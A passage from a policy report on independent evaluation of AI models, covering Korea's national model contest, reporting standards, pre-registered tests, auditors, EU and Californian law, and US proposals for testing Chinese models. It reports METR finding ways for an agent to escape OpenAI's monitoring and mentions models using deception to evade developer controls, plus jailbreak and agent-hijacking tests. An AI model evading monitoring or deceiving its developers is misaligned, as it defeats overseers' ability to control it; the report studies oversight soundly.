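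The contest most strongly affected developers' claims to have built their models from scratch. Shortly before the first evaluation, the head of another Korean start-up alleged that Upstage's model was derived from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage responded with a public verification, and its accuser apologised. Critics also found similarities between SK Telecom's model and a DeepSeek model, but SK Telecom said these were only in the code for running the model (Digital Today describes both disputes). After Naver's removal, the ministry promised more detailed rules, and scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself. Motif then stressed that it had designed its own architecture and its own tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. Few developers elsewhere have to prove where their models came from, so competition for a national title led to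 more checking and disclosure in South Korea.

### How much safety counted

Safety counted towards the score in both rounds. In the first, the NIA and Korea's AI Safety Institute assessed safety and reliability as part of tests worth 10 points. In the second, safety was one of seven fields that made up the NIA's 15 points, alongside reliability, maths, knowledge, long texts, Korean and following instructions. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) lists the fields but does not give their separate weights.

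If the seven fields counted equally, safety was worth about 2.1 of the 100 points. A team that did 20 percentage points better than a rival on safety would have gained about 0.4 points, while Motif was eliminated by 3.2. The teams' total scores on the NIA's tests differed little. SK Telecom led with 13.4, and Motif, which led the index, had 12.7.

The contest put every team through a safety test it hadn't chosen, but gave it little reason to improve its result. The ministry published no safety scores by team, even on August 27. In their statements after the second round, collected by 안 and 서, the teams discussed scale, performance and practical use, and none mentioned a safety result. Press statements are a poor guide to what a company tests, but they show which achievements it expects the public and the government to value.

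### What one contest can show

The contest shows that a government can tie public support to a leaderboard score, and that companies will talk about that score. It can't show how much the contest changed their behaviour, because every team also needed customers and investors, who read the same index. Upstage might have announced its targets without any contest. The prize is also money and chips, so even proof that the contest changed companies' behaviour would show that they respond to subsidies, whether or not they care about Korea's standing.

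LG's total fell from 90.2 in the first round to 69.0 in the second, but the ministry had replaced most of the benchmarks, so the drop is weak evidence about LG's model. Officials call the project a "moving target" and intend to adjust the criteria again. Changing the tests makes it harder for developers to train for them, but it also makes progress harder to measure.

A researcher could compare the tests that Naver, NC AI and Motif publish over the next year with those published by the three companies still in the contest. But the three that left are very different companies, and each left for a different reason, so the findings would apply only to these six. The ministry could run a much better experiment on one question, which is how many points a company gains from a famous name. In February, it could show company names to a random half of the users, hide them from the rest, and compare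 the scores.

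## Proposals for independent evaluation

South Korea's science ministry published every team's scores only after the losing team asked for them. Proposals for independent evaluation would take such decisions away from people whom the results might embarrass. Some would make developers report more detail, some would fix the choice of tests in advance, and others would have outsiders run the tests. In early December 2026, the European Union and California had binding rules, six American companies had made voluntary promises, and several bills were pending in Congress.

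### Enough detail to check a result

The most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. If people grade the test and the developer compares the model with human performance, the standard has 23 questions in six groups.

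| Group | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger in question, which results would establish or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the developer wrote and checked the grading rules, who or what did the grading, and how far graders agreed |
| Test conditions | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get the best performance from the model |
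| Results | Typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Human comparison | Who the people were, how they did and under what conditions, or why there was no such comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong and whether the developer registered this in advance, a forecast, the time between results and release, and any disagreements |

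The question about safeguards addresses a common practice. Developers can test a model only with its safeguards on, which makes it seem less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a jailbreak. The question about timing would show, for example, whether a company released a model the day after getting its test results.

A full report on testing an AI model for weapons-related capabilities might help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues therefore propose letting developers leave out sensitive details if they show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Developers could then no longer cite security as a reason to publish nothing, but readers would have to trust the third party.

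STREAM can't show whether a test was any good, as its creators make clear. It also doesn't ask for a list of the tests a developer ran and then dropped, so a company could report one benchmark perfectly and hide another. And it does nothing about developers that report no dangerous-capability tests, such as Z.ai with GLM-5.2.

*Evaluation Cards* proposes a standard for all kinds of benchmarks. It draws 730 recommendations from 52 papers and sorts them into five stages: designing a test, preparing to run it, running it, maintaining it, and publishing the results. The recommendations include registering the design in advance and keeping some tasks private.

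The catalogue lists each score under the full path to the test that produced it, not just the benchmark's name. For "GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH", the path starts with the MATH family of tests, followed by Artificial Analysis's collection, the MATH-500 benchmark, the advanced questions and the scoring rule. Readers can then see when conflicting scores come from different subsets. Software also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that come only from the developer, and scores that aren't comparable.

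The software collects all this from existing sources because few evaluators filled in the long forms used by earlier schemes. Fields can be left blank. This makes the standard easy to adopt, but the software can't collect information that nobody has published. *Evaluation Cards* doesn't cover promises made before a test, which it leaves to separate registration systems.

Customers don't seem to reward good documentation enough to make voluntary standards spread. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Almost all had a model card, but a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered safety and governance. The measure counts keywords, so it doesn't distinguish a serious safety test from a stock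 disclaimer. Still, if customers cared much about these sections, the more popular models should have longer ones.

### Choosing tests before seeing scores

Pre-commitment deals with the selection that reporting standards miss. CAISI says it fixed its benchmarks in advance for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but outsiders cannot check this. A tester could prove it easily by publishing a hash of its list of tests before the model comes out and the list itself afterwards. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a word. Anyone could then recalculate the hash from the published list and confirm that the list is the original.

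A hash doesn't prove that the tester chose the benchmarks fairly. A developer could run 40 benchmarks in private, pick the best eight, and only then commit to them. Drawing the tests at random after the developer has finished the model would prevent this. In the earlier example, two models are equally good, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3 points per benchmark. Publishing the best 8 of 40 results gives one model a false lead of 4.1 points. A random draw of eight gives an average lead of zero, with a typical error of 3/√8, or about 1 point.

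Random tests may be irrelevant to a company's product. A company that sells a coding assistant, for example, has good reason not to advertise its score in medieval history. It could publish results from any extra tests it liked, as long as it also published the random ones and labelled them as random.

Held-out benchmarks are meant to prevent developers from training on the test questions. The questions are easier to keep secret when a model is open-weight, because testers can run it on their own computers. A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so testing it sends the questions to the developer. CAISI can therefore protect its private tasks more easily when it tests DeepSeek's models than when it tests OpenAI's, unless OpenAI gives it special access or promises to delete the records.

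A tester can check whether its tasks have leaked by holding half of them back. Suppose it has used 100 tasks and kept another 100 in reserve, and a company's next model scores 70% on the used tasks and 55% on the reserved ones. If the two halves are equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The tester could then retire the used tasks and publish them, which would let outsiders check them for errors.

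### Who hires the auditor

Even a company that follows every reporting rule is still evaluating its own models. Several specialised organisations now offer independent evaluations. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures how well AI agents work on their own. Apollo Research in London looks for deception, and SecureBio tests models for knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Researchers from METR and SecureBio also helped to write STREAM.

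These testers depend on companies for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report. METR said this was not true of any other report on its website. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it uses free access to their models. The Future of Life Institute found that other testers do take payment.

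Outside testers can find serious problems when a company gives them access. METR's October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. With deep access, they found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for its most capable models. This is probably the best recent evidence that outside testing can change what a company does, but OpenAI invited the testers, and a company with more to hide might not have invited them.

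Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to make independent AI audits more uniform. AVERI proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's limited outside tests, and the highest would be strong enough to support a treaty between states. Reporting the level would help readers, because "independently tested" can now mean anything from a few days with a chatbot to weeks inside a company.

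When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. The best evidence of this comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

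AI regulators could copy the payment and the rechecks quite easily, perhaps funding them with a levy on companies. Assigning auditors at random is harder because few organisations can test a leading model. AI auditors also have no equivalent of a legal pollution limit, so two honest auditors may disagree about whether a model is safe.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions a proposed oversight framework's reliance on private auditors. It suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than an auditing industry that has to start from scratch. But it warns that a compulsory test before release works only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with releases.

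Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes outside verification of AI, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Competition could attract more expertise, and liability might stop verifiers from competing to be the most lenient. This approach seems more likely to work for accidents than for leaderboards, because investigators can ask who approved a model that helped someone attack a hospital, but nobody investigates a company for choosing eight benchmarks that make its model look good.

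### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever it is based. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models have to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. According to TNW, the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

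Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. They send a full report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, but publish a summary only where the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials may therefore learn much more than the public does, as officials in China also do.

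California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They may report that none did. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

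Thresholds based on computing power can miss efficient models. A common estimate of the calculations in a model's main training run is six times the number of parameters active for each token, times the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴,

which is below both limits. Further training would add to the total, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as risky. But a developer with few chips could build a strong model and owe Californians no report. If Chinese developers fall under the threshold more often than American ones because of export controls, the law will produce more published safety results about American models, without anyone having intended a national difference.

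New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both state laws with a draft federal bill from June 2026. The draft omits one kind of reportable incident that the states include, in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. Changing the definition of a reportable incident can therefore keep an embarrassing type of safety result from the public or officials.

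*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks describe how a company plans to test its models, but readers also need the results. The European and Californian rules partly meet that need, but they cover only severe risks, so neither requires a company to publish its score on a coding benchmark where a competitor did better.

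### Promises in Washington and bills in Congress

President Trump and a group of technology companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such an audit could detect an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, but it would not detect selective benchmark reporting, because a developer can withhold some of a model's scores even when the model works as intended.

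The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now accepted. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of these dated commitments includes publishing their findings.

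Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair description of its enforcement. But six rivals are to hire auditors at the same time, so none is at a disadvantage against the other five. Their Chinese competitors, however, are not part of the accord.

Of the proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act has put the most emphasis on audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original version would have required model cards, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties varying by developer size. Like Senator Budd, Obernolte appealed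 to national rank, promising the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI".

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the July version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer on December 4, compares the revised bill with two others. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The new FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

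Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Its evaluators could see tests a company ran but never published, which no other proposal here would reliably reveal, but they might not be allowed to tell the public.

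None of the three proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

The table compares these schemes with the two kinds of government testing discussed below.

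| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | Who may publish | Whose models | Must safety results appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary | Developer | Developer | Developer | Any country's | Only for tests it reports |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Voluntary | Whoever runs them | Whoever runs them | Anyone | Any country's | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Company and its auditor | Company | No promise to publish | Six American companies' | No |
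| EU AI Act and code | Act in force, code voluntary | Developer, or the Commission for its own tests | Developer, or the Commission for its own tests | Developer, mostly in summary | Any sold in the EU | To officials, and sometimes to the public |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developer | Developer | Developer | Any above the threshold | Yes, in summary, from large developers |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Proposed | Partly a new federal regulator | Unsettled | Varies by bill | In practice mainly American | Varies by bill |
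| International Network's joint tests | Voluntary, under way | Member governments | Member governments | Member governments | Whichever members pick | No |
| CNAS's 72-hour reports | Proposed | Commerce Department, with three others | Congress | Commerce Department | Chinese only | Yes, except classified parts |

### Independent of companies but not of a state

Government testing keeps companies from grading themselves, but it gives the results to people who care about national rank. In May 2026, American companies had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, but the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or what it would do with bad results, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Companies can therefore advertise that the government tested a model even though the public doesn't know what would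 have counted as failing.

In August, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others to review its framework for vetting new models, but it had no plans to publish the framework, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release it, arguing that Congress needed the framework to write laws and that the public must be able to oversee the government's own reviews.

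Officials can reasonably keep hacking tasks secret, but that doesn't justify hiding everything else. A government could still publish the subjects it tests, the number of tasks, the pass mark and the result. Secret rules also give companies involved in the discussions an advantage over start-ups that aren't, because those companies know what to prepare for.

The draft Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act developed, would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that CAISI's director would oversee assessments of AI systems in the United States as well as competitors' systems. That would put American models within CAISI's remit alongside Chinese ones, but it would help readers only if CAISI also published the American results. The Commerce Secretary, whose job includes promoting American industry, would appoint the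 director.

China's arrangements have a similar difficulty. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents Chinese AI safety work abroad. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the leaders' claims of government support credible but the association's exact relationship with the government unclear. A foreign reader of the association's test results couldn't easily know whether officials had approved them.

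*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that experts at a dialogue in summer 2026 generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluation beyond the government institutes. An international organisation would not necessarily provide this independence, since World Bank staff changed China's business ranking. The evaluators would also need funding. Money from companies would create the same conflict of interest that a hired auditor has, and money from a few governments would expose the evaluators to state influence.

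Rival testers may be more useful than a neutral one if the rivals use the same tasks. Suppose the best American model truly leads the best Chinese one by 6 points. American testers choose settings that add 3 points to the lead, and Chinese testers choose settings that subtract 2, so they report leads of 9 and 4. Apart from chance, the 5-point disagreement equals their combined bias, and the average of 6.5 is closer to the truth than either report. Neither country has to trust the other for this to work. But comparing the reports wouldn't reveal a bias that both share, such as a wish to avoid safety tests that would embarrass both countries.

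### Seventy-two hours or several governments

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The deadline would apply to new model families and significant upgrades. The department would announce in advance which developers it covered, and the list would include at least Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai.

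*Red Lines* proposes that CAISI run a standard set of tests that it develops with the Defense, Energy and State departments. The tests would cover at least agent hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship, and officials would receive classified findings within 96 hours. A standard set would stop officials from choosing new tests for each model to get the results they wanted.

A deadline would also stop them from choosing when to publish. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. The article's author, who formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, also wrote the CNAS report.

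CNAS wrote in June that all three American assessments published so far had come out weeks or months late, but the third, CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out a week after the model. CAISI's joint report on Kimi K3 also took a week, and it was only a partial test of hacking. Those two reports are the fastest on record, and the proposal would require CAISI to work more than twice as fast. Automated jailbreak and censorship tests could probably meet the deadline, but long simulated attacks and tests with human experts probably couldn't. *Red Lines* replies that even a preliminary assessment would be better than none while American companies are already adopting the model.

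The proposed cost is $10 million to $20 million a year. If each of the seven developers made four major releases a year, CAISI would have about $360,000 to $710,000 for each release. Some companies reportedly spend roughly that much on a top score on one benchmark, so it would pay for a basic check rather than a thorough one. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would support a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models. Either figure is tiny compared with what AI companies spend, so cost is a weak objection for the United States, though a stronger one for smaller countries.

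The proposal would probably affect what Chinese developers publish. They might release their own jailbreak results first to explain them, as Z.ai may have done with ExploitBench, or they might leave the testing to CAISI and publish less.

*Red Lines* argues against judging Chinese AI by its distance from American AI. A growing American lead makes policymakers complacent, and a shrinking one makes them defeatist. A model that can carry out a cyberattack is also dangerous regardless of what American models can do. This is a good argument for reporting whether a model passes a fixed threshold instead of where it ranks. But the assessments it proposes would also compare each model with its American and Chinese peers, giving reporters a new national comparison in launch week, when they are most likely to use one.

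The 72-hour rule also leaves out American models. *Red Lines* calls its recommendations "complementary to actions to degrade the Chinese AI ecosystem", so a buyer in India or Brazil would have reason to doubt that Commerce would readily publish results favourable to Chinese models. Applying the same tests and deadline to American models would remove much of that doubt. For closed models, this would require a law or the companies' consent.

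In joint testing, several governments share the choice of tests. The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Just Security counts ten member governments, including the American and British ones, and *Red Lines* counts eleven. China is not a member.

The Network's early exercises were mostly about how to test. Members first worked together on Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Singapore led a second exercise, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, which a single country working in its own language could easily have missed. The testers also found that people still needed to check the AI models that graded the answers. A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents. The exercises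 took months and did not rank countries, so they are more useful for building a shared method than for informing buyers in the week a model launches.

The British and American test of Kimi K3 combined some of the advantages of both approaches, because two governments agreed on a result within a week. Just Security, which advocates making such assessments routine, notes that Britain's institute had published only on American systems until 2026, while CAISI's recent reports have all covered Chinese ones. Standing joint tests could fill both gaps if the partners agreed to cover everyone's models.

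CNAS doubts that the Network can do this, because it has no power to coordinate restrictions and some of its members hedge between Washington and Beijing. CNAS would prefer that the United States meet monthly with a smaller group, beginning with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan. They would agree on a common protocol for testing Chinese systems, coordinate publication and take joint action against Chinese developers. CNAS recommends dissolving the group if it achieves nothing measurable in its first year. Such a group could move faster than the Network, but Chinese readers would see ten testers on the same side. Agreement from the hedging members that CNAS distrusts would be most persuasive in Beijing.

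Direct cooperation between the United States and China faces practical obstacles as well as distrust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how, in both countries, the ability to test models and the authority to make policy often lie with different people. An agreement between the two presidents could therefore fail because nobody below them had both the skill and the authority to carry it out.

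The leading American companies don't sell access to their closed models in China, so a joint trial could begin with open-weight models from both countries, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and an older DeepSeek model. Each side would supply half the tasks, publish a hash of its analysis plan and run the full set on its own computers. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and the tasks could leave out weapons and hacking. If the two sets of scores agreed, both governments would have a tested method to use on harder subjects. If they didn't, the published plans and settings would help explain why.
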